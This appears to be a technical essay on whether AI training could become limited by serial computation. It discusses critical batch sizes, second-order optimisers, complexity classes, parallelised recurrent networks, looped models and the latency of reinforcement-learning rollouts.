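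Because the wall scales with the square of the batch size, it is very sensitive to a fall in batch size. If a new training method worked best with batches of 4,000 tokens (about one document) instead of 4 million, the wall would drop by a factor of a million, to about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is close to the size of DeepSeek's run. Companies with GPUs would already be near that limit, while a chip with a tenth of the latency could complete a run a hundred times as large in the same time. A large enough fall in the useful batch size would therefore be sufficient to create a serial regime, without an exotic new kind of computation.

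By the same estimate, a group of GPUs could in principle narrow the 50-fold speed gap in Gwern's example to less than fourfold. The group would have to divide a 100-layer model finely enough to reach the 3.6-millisecond minimum, compared with 1 millisecond for the fastest chip. In practice, limited bandwidth would probably keep their time well above that minimum.

### Second-order optimisers

Gwern's list of possible triggers for a serial regime begins with second-order optimisers. The experiments so far point mostly the other way.

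An ordinary optimiser uses the gradient, which is the slope of the error at the current weights, and has little information about how that slope will change. In a neural network, the error curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. A step small enough to be safe in the sharply curved directions makes little progress in the flat ones, so training takes many steps even when the gradient contains no noise. Newton's method, the classic second-order optimiser, divides the gradient by the curvature, so it takes short steps in sharply curved directions and long steps in nearly flat ones. But a full description of the curvature has an entry for every pair of weights, which is about 2 × 10^16 numbers for a model with 150 million weights.

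The trade-off equation suggests that a second-order method would raise the critical batch size, E_min/S_min, because it should lower S_min much more than E_min. With small batches, the main obstacle is noise, which knowing the curvature does not remove. With very large batches, the noise is gone and the remaining obstacle is uneven curvature, which a second-order method can correct for.

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested this on models with up to 150 million weights. They used the Gauss-Newton method, a variant of Newton's method that keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's output but ignores the curvature of the model. They trained with each optimiser on batches so large that increasing the batch size no longer reduced the number of steps. Gauss-Newton reached the target loss in 54 steps, compared with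 292 for SOAP, a practical optimiser that uses approximate curvature.

The critical batch size also rose. With AdamW, the standard version of Adam, larger batches stopped reducing the number of steps at about 4 million tokens per batch, while with Gauss-Newton they were still reducing it at 40 million. In another test, where every run trained on 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton with batches of 120 million tokens reached a loss of 3.45, nearly as low as the 3.4 that AdamW reached with batches a hundredth of that size. AdamW's loss with batches of 120 million was above 4.4.

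Gauss-Newton takes 54 steps to SOAP's 292, but training is less parallel than this suggests because each Gauss-Newton step contains a long serial calculation. The full curvature matrix is too large to store, so Abreu and colleagues build a simpler, bowl-shaped approximation of the loss around the current weights and search for its lowest point with another optimiser, Muon. Muon works through the batch in order, in portions of about 131,000 tokens, so a batch of 240 million tokens requires some 1,800 inner steps. The 54 Gauss-Newton steps therefore contain nearly 100,000 sequential inner steps, whereas SOAP has no such inner loop.

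This version of Gauss-Newton is hundreds of times more serial than SOAP by the measure that matters for latency. It was also about 1.5 times slower than standard training. Abreu and colleagues present it as a way to find out how much exact curvature could achieve, not as a practical optimiser.

Whether second-order training would favour GPUs depends on how much of its benefit remains when the inner calculation is much shorter. In one of their results, a version that treats each layer separately, ignoring how layers affect one another, reached the target in 78 steps. This is encouraging for GPU owners because different chips could calculate the updates for different layers at the same time. If someone found an approximation that came close to 78 steps with only a few inner operations, training could use many more chips than it does now.

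If nobody does, the long inner loop would suit low-latency chips, but the experiment gives companies no reason to use the method. Gwern's scenario needs an optimiser that extracts more from the data than a simple optimiser with small batches does, and this form of Gauss-Newton can do no better than ordinary Muon trained directly on the same small portions.

### Muon at large batches

Muon is itself an approximate second-order method, but it takes little computation. It averages recent gradients, treats the average for each layer as a matrix, and rescales the matrix so that the update is equally strong in all directions. The rescaling takes a short series of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. Other researchers have used Muon on models with up to 16 billion weights and reported improvements of about 50% over AdamW.

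In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, Muon and SOAP kept gaining from larger batches up to about 12 million tokens, three times the limit for AdamW. Schaipp cites a 2025 study by the company Essential AI that also found Muon tolerates larger batches. If the threefold gain held for the largest models, it would raise the latency wall ninefold. The measurement comes from a model with 150 million weights, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but its direction, towards more parallel training, matches the theory.

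### Very small batches

Training on one example at a time would be the most direct route to a serial regime. It would beat large-batch training only if tiny batches needed far less data, and the trade-off equation suggests the saving would be small. In Zhang and colleagues' fit for the model with 1.2 billion weights, training on single sequences would save less than a fifth of the data used at the critical batch size, but would take 43 million steps instead of 21,000.

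Even that saving may not be available, because a batch can also be too small. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million weights at eight batch sizes, using the same amount of data and tuning the settings for each. The loss was lowest, at 2.563, with batches of 252 sequences. It was slightly higher, at 2.579, with 63 sequences, and it rose to 2.592 with 1,008 and 2.891 with 8,064.

Researchers disagree about what causes this penalty, but poor settings may be partly responsible. Adam keeps a running average of the size of recent gradients, and with small batches that average has to cover more steps to be reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging over more steps improved training substantially for batches below 262,000 tokens. Bergsma and colleagues found only small differences among small batches after tuning weight decay, a setting that gradually shrinks the weights.

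Schaipp's formula implies that any target loss has a minimum batch size, below which no amount of training will reach it, because the formula's batch term, b/M^β, does not shrink as the number of steps increases. Zhou and colleagues also derive a minimum batch size. If such a minimum exists, training on single examples with present optimisers would fail to reach the best losses. If small batches do worse only because they are poorly tuned, single-example training would reach those losses with about the same amount of data but vastly more steps. In either case, a company would have no reason to switch to single examples, although small batches remain useful to people who have only a few chips.

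### Chosen and synthesised examples

All of these experiments trained models on ordinary text in no special order. The results could change if a company found a way to choose or write the examples that would teach the model most at each point in training. The theory of gradient noise gives some idea of what would happen, although this is deduction rather than measurement.

Suppose the chosen examples have similar gradients. The variance tr(Σ) then falls, which lowers the critical batch size. If the critical batch size fell to a tenth, the run would need a tenth of the data but the same number of steps, because S_min stays the same. It would take as long as before but use a tenth of the chips. That would reduce demand for chips, but it would give low-latency chips no further advantage, and the company could use its spare GPUs to train a larger model.

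Scoring the candidates could also use the spare GPUs. Each candidate requires one forward pass through the model, which takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so a company that scored 30 candidates for every one it kept would use about ten times as much computation for scoring as for training. The GPUs would have to use slightly outdated weights to score candidates while the main run continued.

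Serial training would have the advantage in a narrower case, where each example corrects what the model still got wrong after the previous one. Examples chosen at the same time would then mostly repeat each other, so the useful batch would shrink towards a single example and the number of steps would rise towards the number of examples. Training this way could still be worthwhile if it needed far fewer examples. A run that needed a millionth of today's data, one example at a time, would take fewer steps than DeepSeek's did.

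If a training step has to wait for a model to generate its examples, the time taken to generate the longest one adds to the length of the step. Reinforcement learning already works this way, so it is a more immediate source of serial work than any of the optimisers described here.

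## Problems that need many steps in order, and the recurrent models that could solve them

A serial regime could arise if the tasks people want AI to do can only be done one step at a time. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (ICLR 2026), Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems move are tasks of this kind.

Their first example is Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill in many blanks independently, but in a hard one, each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

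### Problems with no known parallel shortcut

Computer scientists classify problems by how the effort of solving them grows with the length of the input, n. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

The class TC contains the problems that a wide but shallow circuit can solve. For an input of n bits, the circuit may have a polynomial number of logic gates, but its depth must be polylogarithmic, meaning at most a fixed power of log n. For a million bits, log n is about 20 and (log n)² is about 400. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The circuit must also be easy to construct, since otherwise a designer could build the results of a long calculation into the wiring. TC⁰ is the part of TC where the depth stays constant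 as the input grows, and TC¹ is the part where the depth can grow in proportion to log n.

Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC. The best candidates within P are the P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if a program with very little memory can translate every other problem in P into it. Such translations are easy to do in parallel, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P.

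The standard example is the circuit value problem, in which the task is to compute the output of a given circuit on a given input. The obvious method is to order the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed it, then evaluate them in that order. A shallow circuit takes only a few rounds, because many gates can be evaluated at the same time. If the circuit is a million layers deep and each layer mixes the results of the one before, nobody knows a general way to skip ahead.

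Much simpler systems can be just as hard to predict. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. Eight rules determine a cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so predicting a cell n steps later is P-complete. Colliding billiard balls can also imitate a computer, and Liu and colleagues conclude that predicting the motion of many bodies is inherently serial.

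An inherently serial problem can still use many processors. Predicting a cell n rows later in Rule 110 takes roughly n² updates, but only n rounds, because all the cells in a row can be updated at once. The ratio of work to depth is about n, so a prediction a million rows ahead could use about a million processors. Extra processors apparently cannot cut the number of rounds from n to something like log n. A problem can also belong to TC even if its fast parallel method needs n³ processors, which nobody could afford for a large n. These classes are therefore a poor guide to how many GPUs a task can use.

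The argument also assumes that TC is smaller than P, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. AI has begun to settle related questions. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That result does not settle whether TC is smaller than P. If TC and P were equal, every problem in P would have a fast parallel method in principle, and the hypothesis would lose its theoretical basis.

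Even if the assumption is true, it concerns only the hardest cases. A parallel method might still solve most cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. For problems harder than those in P, the main obstacle is usually the number of possibilities to search, and many processors can split up that search.

### What one pass of a Transformer can compute

A Transformer with 96 layers processes a prompt in 96 sequential steps, whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000. Each layer consists of sums and products, which circuits with majority gates can compute in constant depth. A single pass through a fixed number of layers with limited numerical precision therefore stays within TC⁰.

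Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row, gives n instructions that each rearrange them, and asks for the final order. A person could keep track of the current order and update it after each instruction. A parallel machine could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, as it does when adding a long list of numbers, and finish in about log n rounds. The problem is therefore in TC and is not inherently serial, but theorists believe it lies outside TC⁰. If so, no fixed number of layers can handle lists of every length in one pass, unless the model is large enough to memorise a table of 120ⁿ entries (five cups can stand in 120 orders).

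A model can escape this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each new token requires another pass through all the layers, which can use every token written so far. A 96-layer model needs 96 sequential layer computations to read 32,768 tokens, but 3,145,728 to write them. If the number of tokens can grow as a power of n, a Transformer can in principle solve any problem in P. For the circuit value problem, it could write down each gate's output in turn.

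William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal named the general pattern the parallelism trade-off. Any architecture as easy to parallelise as the Transformer must fail on inherently serial problems. This is true almost by definition, since an architecture that solved such a problem in a few parallel steps would show that the problem was not inherently serial. No parallel architecture can therefore remove the trade-off, though a better one might make it matter less in practice.

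A model can take many steps in order and still remain subject to the limit. Diffusion models generate an image or a text by starting from random noise and removing it over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰, is well trained and produces an answer of fixed size, the whole process solves only problems in TC⁰, even with unlimited rounds. They cite experiments that fit this result. In one, image quality stopped improving at about 300 rounds, and in another, a language model did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. A procedure that looks serial can therefore have a parallel shortcut that nobody has found.

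### Evidence from reasoning and control tasks

The theory describes what happens as problems grow, so it doesn't establish how many sequential steps are needed for the problems people care about. Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical questions resemble the circuit value problem, because solving them means working through a network of quantities in order. But a school arithmetic problem may need only a few steps, which a large model could carry out within its layers. The comparison is stronger for long proofs and long plans.

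They also cite experiments that compared writing one long chain of reasoning with writing several shorter chains and taking a majority vote on the answer. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck tested both methods with the same number of tokens on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems, and the long chains consistently scored higher. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found something similar on graduate-level science questions, where voting stopped helping while longer chains continued to improve the score until they filled the model's context window.

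This is good evidence that sequential reasoning is more valuable than independent repetition. It is weaker evidence about parallel computation in general, because majority voting is one of the crudest ways to use it. Separate attempts cannot use each other's partial results, and a vote fails when the correct answer is rare. The comparison also holds the number of tokens equal but not the time taken, since short chains can run in parallel and finish sooner.

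Kevin Wang and colleagues compared deeper networks with wider ones in simulated robot control. On a humanoid task, a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network had roughly a hundred times as many weights. Eight layers are still very few, and any GPU can run them quickly. The result shows that depth and width are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the task needs thousands of sequential steps.

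Liu and colleagues also count tree search as serial computation and show that a program for the board game Hex plays better when it examines more positions. That evidence is ambiguous, because a program can examine many branches of a tree at once. They acknowledge that researchers still need to measure how serial real tasks are and suggest testing each task with different proportions of serial and parallel computation.

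### Solving a problem and learning to solve it

Training a model may not require many steps in order, even if the task it learns does. Liu and colleagues' formal results cover only trained models whose weights no longer change. They tried to find or prove similar theorems about training and failed, but they expect others to succeed.

The circuit value problem shows that training can be fully parallel even when the trained model has to work serially. Suppose that the training data contain circuits together with the output of every gate, listed in order. To predict the next output, the model only has to look up the inputs of one gate and apply a simple rule. Since the whole list already exists, the model can train on every gate at the same time, just as it trains on every position of an ordinary text. When the trained model is given a new circuit, it has to work out the outputs one gate at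 a time.

Producing the worked solutions takes sequential steps. If a simple program can write them, it can work on a million circuits in parallel, so total throughput matters more than the time each circuit takes. The hypothesis is therefore a stronger reason to expect demand for fast chips that run models than for fast chips that train them.

The serial work could enter training itself in two ways. The model may have to generate its own chains of thought during training, as in reinforcement learning. Or the network may do the serial work internally, leaving no written record of the intermediate steps to train on. Recurrent networks are the main example of this second case.

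### Backpropagation through a recurrent network

The hidden state of a recurrent network at position l is

h_l = f(h_{l−1}, x_l)

where x_l is the token at that position and f is the network's update rule. Training has to go back through this chain of states. If g_l is the gradient of the error with respect to the state h_l, and J_l is the matrix that describes how a small change in h_{l−1} would change h_l, then

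g_{l−1} = J_lᵀ g_l + (the direct effect of h_{l−1} on the error)

The backward pass runs from the last token to the first, so in the straightforward method it also takes time proportional to the length of the text.

Liu and colleagues say a 96-layer recurrent network has a depth of 96n sequential steps for n tokens. That is correct if the top layer's result at one token feeds into the bottom layer at the next. In the common design, each layer keeps its own state, so the second layer can process the first token while the first layer processes the second. The longest chain is then n + 95 steps, which still grows with the length of the text.

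By a rough calculation, having to process tokens in order would not be an obstacle for the owner of a GPU data centre if the texts were 4,000 tokens long. Suppose somebody repeated the DeepSeek-V4 run, with its 350,000 training steps, using a recurrent network of the common design. Each token in a text would add one matrix multiplication to the chain in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. At Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure of 9 microseconds per multiplication, the chain would set a minimum of about seven hours for the whole run. Each batch of 94 million tokens would also contain over 23,000 such texts, which the GPUs could process side by side.

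If every text had a million tokens, the minimum training time would rise to about 73 days, and a batch would contain only 94 texts. Spread over 73 days, the run's 10²⁵ operations would keep only about 1,600 H100s busy at their theoretical top speed. A chip with a tenth of the latency could finish the run in about a week. Recurrence would therefore threaten the value of GPUs only if texts were very long and nobody could compute the states in parallel.

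### Solving for every state at once

Some recurrent networks have an easy parallel method. State-space models such as Mamba, which became a popular alternative to Transformers, restrict the update of the state to a linear rule:

h_l = A_l h_{l−1} + b_l

Two such updates in a row are equivalent to a single update of the same kind, with the matrix A_{l+1}A_l and the constant A_{l+1}b_l + b_{l+1}. A GPU can therefore combine the updates in pairs, just as the instructions for the cups can be combined. This procedure, called a parallel scan, computes all L states in about log₂ L rounds. But linear updates limit what the network can compute. One pass of Mamba, like one pass of a Transformer, can solve only problems in TC⁰.

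The scan does not work directly on a nonlinear network, because two nonlinear updates usually combine into a more complicated function with no compact form to store. In 2023 two groups of researchers, one led by Federico Danieli and the other by Yi Heng Lim, found a way round this, which combines the scan with Newton's method for solving equations:

1. Treat the whole sequence as one system of L equations, h_l − f(h_{l−1}, x_l) = 0, in which all the states are unknown.
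2. Guess every state at once, for example by setting them all to zero.
3. At every position in parallel, compute the error r_l = f(h_{l−1}, x_l) − h_l and the matrix J_l, using the guessed states.
4. Replace f near each guess with a straight-line approximation. The corrections δ_l then follow the linear rule δ_l = J_l δ_{l−1} + r_l, so a parallel scan can find them all in about log₂ L rounds.
5. Add the corrections to the guesses, and repeat from step 3 until the errors are negligible.

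For example, a network's state can be a single number that starts at zero and follows the update rule h_l = 1 + h_{l−1}²/8.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Far along |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one iteration | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two iterations | 1 | 1.125 | 1.156 | 1.164 | 1.167 |
| True state | 1 | 1.125 | 1.158 | 1.168 | 1.172 |

Every state is within 0.005 of the true value after two iterations and within 0.000005 after three, whether the sequence has ten positions or ten million. The iterations produce the same network's output, correct to many decimal places, rather than that of a simpler network.

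The backward pass needs only a single scan from the end of the text to the beginning, with no guessing, because the rule for the gradients is already linear.

In theory the method always finds the right answer within L iterations, since each iteration makes at least one more state exact. But L iterations would take longer than working through the text in order, so the method is useful only if a few iterations are enough.

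### ParaRNN

In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested the method on language models. They adapted two classic recurrent designs, the GRU and the LSTM, and trained versions with 400 million to 7 billion weights. Three Newton iterations were enough in every case. For a text of 512 tokens, that means about 27 rounds of scanning instead of 512 sequential steps. The parallel method was up to 665 times as fast as a simple sequential one.

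Danieli and colleagues had to change the networks to make this practical. If the hidden state has d numbers, each J_l is a matrix with d² entries, and multiplying two of them takes about d³ operations. The researchers made each number in the state depend only on its own previous value or, in the LSTM, on a pair of values. The matrices then have so few nonzero entries that the number of operations grows only in proportion to d. Other layers mix the numbers afterwards, but the restricted cells are still less expressive than the originals, which can mix the whole state at every token.

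The paper compared the largest models with a Transformer and Mamba2, a newer version of Mamba, all of about the same size. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model, about 7 billion weights | Perplexity | HellaSwag score, with ten examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
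| Mamba2 | 8.62 | 69.8% |
| Adapted LSTM | 9.16 | 62.5% |
| Adapted GRU | 9.19 | 65.9% |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 63.0% |

Both recurrent models predicted text slightly better than the Transformer, and the GRU also beat it on HellaSwag. Mamba2 did best on both measures even though its updates are linear, so the nonlinear updates brought no visible advantage on ordinary language. All four models were weak by 2026 standards, scoring between 23% and 27% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%.

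The nonlinear networks did show an advantage on small artificial tasks. A single-layer GRU and LSTM each learned to tell with perfect accuracy whether a string contained an even or odd number of ones, whereas Mamba2 and the Transformer did no better than chance. This task is within TC⁰, so the failures reflect what one layer learned and not the theoretical limit.

Gwern suggests several possible triggers for a serial regime, including a return to recurrent networks that cannot process a whole text at once during training. *ParaRNN* makes this return less likely by showing that at least some nonlinear recurrent networks can train efficiently on ordinary GPUs. A company that wanted the benefits of recurrence, such as a generation speed that doesn't fall as the text grows, could probably use one of these networks instead.

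### Predictable and chaotic networks

Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford, works out when a few iterations are enough. The answer depends mostly on whether the system forgets small disturbances or amplifies them. The measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent:

λ = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × log ‖J_T J_{T−1} … J_1‖

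A small difference between two starting states is multiplied by about e^{λt} after t steps. Over 100 steps, the difference shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 if λ is −0.1 and grows by the same factor if λ is +0.1. In the one-number example above, λ is about −1.2, which is why the method settled so quickly.

Gonzalez shows that when λ is negative, the method can finish in about log T iterations for a sequence of T steps. Each iteration takes about log T rounds, so the total depth is proportional to (log T)². When λ is positive, errors in the guess grow along the sequence faster than the corrections can remove them, and the number of iterations can approach T.

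Gonzalez confirmed this in experiments with recurrent networks of 100 units each, adjusting the size of their random weights to make them more or less chaotic. Over sequences of 1,000 steps, the number of iterations rose sharply as λ passed zero. On an H100 GPU, the parallel method was about ten times as fast as sequential evaluation for predictable networks, but 10 to 100 times slower for chaotic ones.

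Another test used nine chaotic systems from physics and other sciences, each simulated for 30,000 steps. The Lorenz system, a simple model of atmospheric convection, needed all 30,000 iterations. Gonzalez then simulated an "observer" of the same system, a copy that continually corrects itself with partial measurements of the original, and it needed only three iterations. Across the nine systems, the originals needed between 697 and 30,000 iterations and their observers between 2 and 14. The equations in each pair were closely related, so the difference came from how sensitive each system was to small errors.

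This kind of limit has been known since 1975, when Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung, prompted by an early parallel computer called ILLIAC IV, showed that parallel processors speed up linear recurrences but generally not those that involve squares or higher powers. The one-number example contains a square, but Newton's method can still speed it up because an approximate answer, correct to many decimal places, is enough and can be computed in parallel.

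The parallelism trade-off still applies to this method. If a recurrent network solved an inherently serial problem and Newton's method always found its states in a few iterations, the whole calculation would have a small depth, so the problem would be in TC and would not be inherently serial. The networks that can train this way therefore do not use the full serial power of recurrence. If a future model needed that power, training it on long sequences would be slow on any number of GPUs.

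Useful networks may also lie close to the boundary. A network in which small disturbances fade quickly also tends to lose information from early in the text. Gonzalez cites work suggesting that the best recurrent networks have a λ as close to zero as possible without becoming chaotic, which is where the parallel method begins to work less well. In one experiment with a small GRU trained to produce a noisy wave of 10,000 steps, sequential evaluation took 96 milliseconds and the fastest parallel version took 221.

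Even for predictable networks, the parallel method reduces latency but also lowers throughput. If T processors each worked through a separate sequence, they would produce T new states at every step. Working together on one sequence, they need about (log T)² steps to produce the same number. When T is 1,000, throughput falls by a factor of about 100. A company with enough independent texts would do better to process many at once, each one sequentially, as long as the batch did not exceed the critical batch size. The parallel method is useful when there are only a few texts and they are long.

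Gonzalez reports that the method rarely works reliably with numbers shorter than 32 bits, whereas modern GPUs run fastest with 16 bits or fewer. A recurrent model that needed 32-bit arithmetic would keep the GPUs in use but get much less computation from each one.

### Looped models

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it predicts each token. Each pass processes the same text using the previous pass's results, so the model can take more steps without having more weights. If a model runs *a* layers once and *b* layers *r* times, each token passes through *a* + *rb* layers. A 60-layer model that ran its middle 40 layers four times would have a depth of 20 + 4 × 40 = 180 layers, three times its normal depth.

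A chain of thought also adds depth, but it has to compress the result of each pass into a written token, while a loop carries forward the full list of numbers for every position. A loop can also do more computation on one token without making the text longer, although each token then takes longer to write.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a Transformer can solve problems in TC¹, such as the cup problem, if the number of loops grows in proportion to log n. This growth is very slow, since log₂ n is about 12 for 4,000 tokens and about 20 for a million. A fixed number of loops adds depth but leaves the model within TC⁰. To solve inherently serial problems without a chain of thought, a model would need the number of loops to grow much faster than log n, for instance in proportion to the length of the problem.

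Looping makes training more serial, but much less so than using a recurrent network that reads one token at a time. Within each loop, the model can still process all positions of a text together, as an ordinary Transformer does, so the depth of a pass depends on the number of loops and not on the length of the text. In the 60-layer example, the minimum time for a training step would triple. At the latency wall, a run of a given duration could therefore process only a third as many tokens.

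That would hardly affect companies today, since their runs are far below the wall. The extra passes consist of the same large matrix multiplications, so a looped model gives GPUs more parallel work per token. A model would need thousands of loops before they limited a run the size of DeepSeek's. At 9 microseconds per multiplication, 10,000 repetitions of a 40-layer block would take at least 14 seconds per training step, or about 58 days over 350,000 steps.

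Training through many loops is difficult because the backward pass normally has to retrace every repetition, and long chains of repeated layers can make gradients unstable. Liu and colleagues suggest implicit gradients as a possible remedy. This technique, which Guan Wang and colleagues used in their *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), estimates the gradient from the loop's final state without going back through the earlier steps. It would remove much of the serial work from the backward pass, but the forward pass would still have to run every loop in order.

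## Reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning

Reinforcement learning is the most serial part of current AI training, because the model has to generate its own training text one token at a time.

### The loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a batch of problems, usually several times each. Every complete attempt is a rollout.
2. A program scores the rollouts, for instance by checking the final answer or running tests on the code.
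3. The trainer changes the weights so that the better rollouts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The chips that generate rollouts receive the new weights and start again.

A common method, GRPO, judges each rollout against other attempts at the same problem. If r_i is a rollout's score, r̄ the average score in its group and σ the standard deviation, the rollout's advantage is

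A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

If four of 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The trainer adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to the attempt's advantage. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 99% chance in 512.

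Most of this work is parallel. Rollouts do not depend on each other, so thousands can run side by side, and once they are finished the trainer can process all their tokens together. Only the generation within each rollout is serial. Generating rollouts also takes most of the hardware. In a typical run from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), a study led from Meta, 64 of 80 GPUs generated rollouts and 16 trained the model.

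### How long an update has to wait

A rollout of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes if the chips generate 50 tokens per second for each rollout. If each update waits for one such rollout, 1,000 updates take 23 days, however many GPUs the company owns. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same 1,000 updates take a little over one day.

Real runs are close to this range. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 7,400 updates. A run of that length, with answers of up to 14,336 tokens generated at 50 tokens per second, would take 25 days if every update waited for a full-length answer.

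The slowest rollout determines how long the whole batch takes, and it can take much longer than the rest. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that the longest 1% of answers are more than ten times as long as the median. If the median answer in the example has 10,000 tokens, half the rollouts finish within three and a half minutes, and their chips are then mostly idle for the next half-hour.

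Generation takes up only part of each step, however. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) timed the stages for a reasoning model with 8 billion weights on 32 NVIDIA GPUs. Generation took 134 of the 185 seconds in an average step. By Amdahl's law, chips that wrote tokens 20 times as fast would make that step only about three times as fast, unless the company also added GPUs to speed up the other stages.

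### More rollouts per update

Larger batches can shorten a training run by reducing the number of updates it needs. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight model on mathematics at Tencent, using 64 to 4,096 problems per update and eight rollouts per problem. They raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Between 64 and 1,024 problems, the model learned about as much from each rollout at every batch size, so training with 1,024 problems per update took about a sixteenth as many updates as training with 64. This no longer held at 2,048 problems or more, much as it stops holding in pretraining beyond the critical batch size.

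If the run in the example could enlarge its batch 16-fold on the same terms, it would need 63 updates and could finish in a day and a half at 50 tokens per second. It would also need far more GPUs at once, which would benefit anyone who already owns them.

Even without extra chips, larger batches cut the time to reach a target score by up to 29%, because more rollouts shared each fetch of the weights from memory. The learning rate had to rise with the batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more rollouts and the run took longer.

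### Training on slightly stale rollouts

In asynchronous training, the generating chips keep writing while the trainer updates the weights. The trainer then learns from rollouts that an older version of the model wrote. If a rollout takes time L and may be at most K updates old when the trainer uses it, the trainer can make about K updates in the time it takes to write one rollout. A run of N updates therefore needs at least

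N × L / K

With K = 8, the minimum time for the 1,000-update example falls from 23 days to 2.9 because eight batches of rollouts run at the same time. Asynchronous training therefore turns much of the serial wait into parallel work.

The measured gains are smaller than eightfold, because waiting is rarely the only thing slowing the run that engineers start from. Hu and colleagues' system lets a rollout that is unfinished when the weights change continue under the old version on its own group of chips. When training a 32-billion-weight model on 128 GPUs, the system processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. On 4,096 accelerators, with a model of about 500 billion weights, it made the rollout phase 3.6 times as fast for mathematics and up to 6.2 times as fast for agents, whose rollouts are longer and more uneven.

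Stale rollouts can make the model worse. The trainer corrects for their age using the ratio between the new and old versions' probabilities of writing the same text. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that these ratios can become very large, so a few rollouts dominate the gradient and make it noisier. Over 100 steps, Hu and colleagues' system matched synchronous training, but two other asynchronous methods ended with lower rewards. One of them paused unfinished rollouts at each update and continued them with the new weights.

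Khatri and colleagues had better results with a similar method, in which generators switch to the new weights in the middle of a rollout. It needed less computation than a more conventional asynchronous method to reach about the same final performance, and it worked as well with a limit of eight updates as with four. The two studies used different corrections and very different run lengths, so staleness alone probably doesn't explain the loss of quality.

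Training becomes unstable if the rollouts are too stale. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that stability depends roughly on staleness multiplied by the learning rate. A company already at the limit of stability would have to halve its learning rate to double the staleness, and if it then needed twice as many updates, it would save no time. Training can also collapse late, so an unstable setting may look safe in a short test.

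Better algorithms are keeping training stable at longer lags. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept a 1.5-billion-weight model stable for 6,000 updates at a lag of four and a 30-billion-weight model stable for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight. It uses one rollout per problem, so no rollout has to wait for others in its group.

### Cutting off the slowest rollouts

Engineers can also start more rollouts than they need and discard the unfinished ones once they have enough, as some systems do. This saves time but biases training towards short answers. Hu and colleagues at Meituan argue that the longest answers are often the most valuable because they contain the most elaborate reasoning. Discarding rollouts for being too stale has a similar effect. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that it may remove the harder problems, since those take longest to answer.

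Khatri and colleagues instead inserted a sentence, at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, telling the model that time was up and that it should give its final answer. The rollout still received a score, so the work was not wasted. Some answers still overran their limit, and training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of answers did.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a single rollout. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model gave a token probability p and the large model gives it q, the large model accepts the token with probability min(1, q/p). At the first rejection, the large model samples a replacement. This procedure corrects exactly for the draft model's mistakes, so rollouts follow the same distribution as they would without the draft model.

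The method works because decoding leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. Checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the GPU fetches the weights only once in either case. The method should therefore help most near the end of a batch, when only a few responses are still being generated.

Iso and colleagues had the draft model propose three tokens at a time. Generation became 1.5 times as fast for a model that could already reason and 1.8 times as fast for one that started without reasoning training. Whole training steps became 1.35 and 1.41 times as fast, respectively, and accuracy changed over training almost as it did with ordinary decoding. Longer drafts were less useful because the large model rejected more of the proposed tokens. With five proposed tokens, the reasoning model generated text more slowly than with no draft at all.

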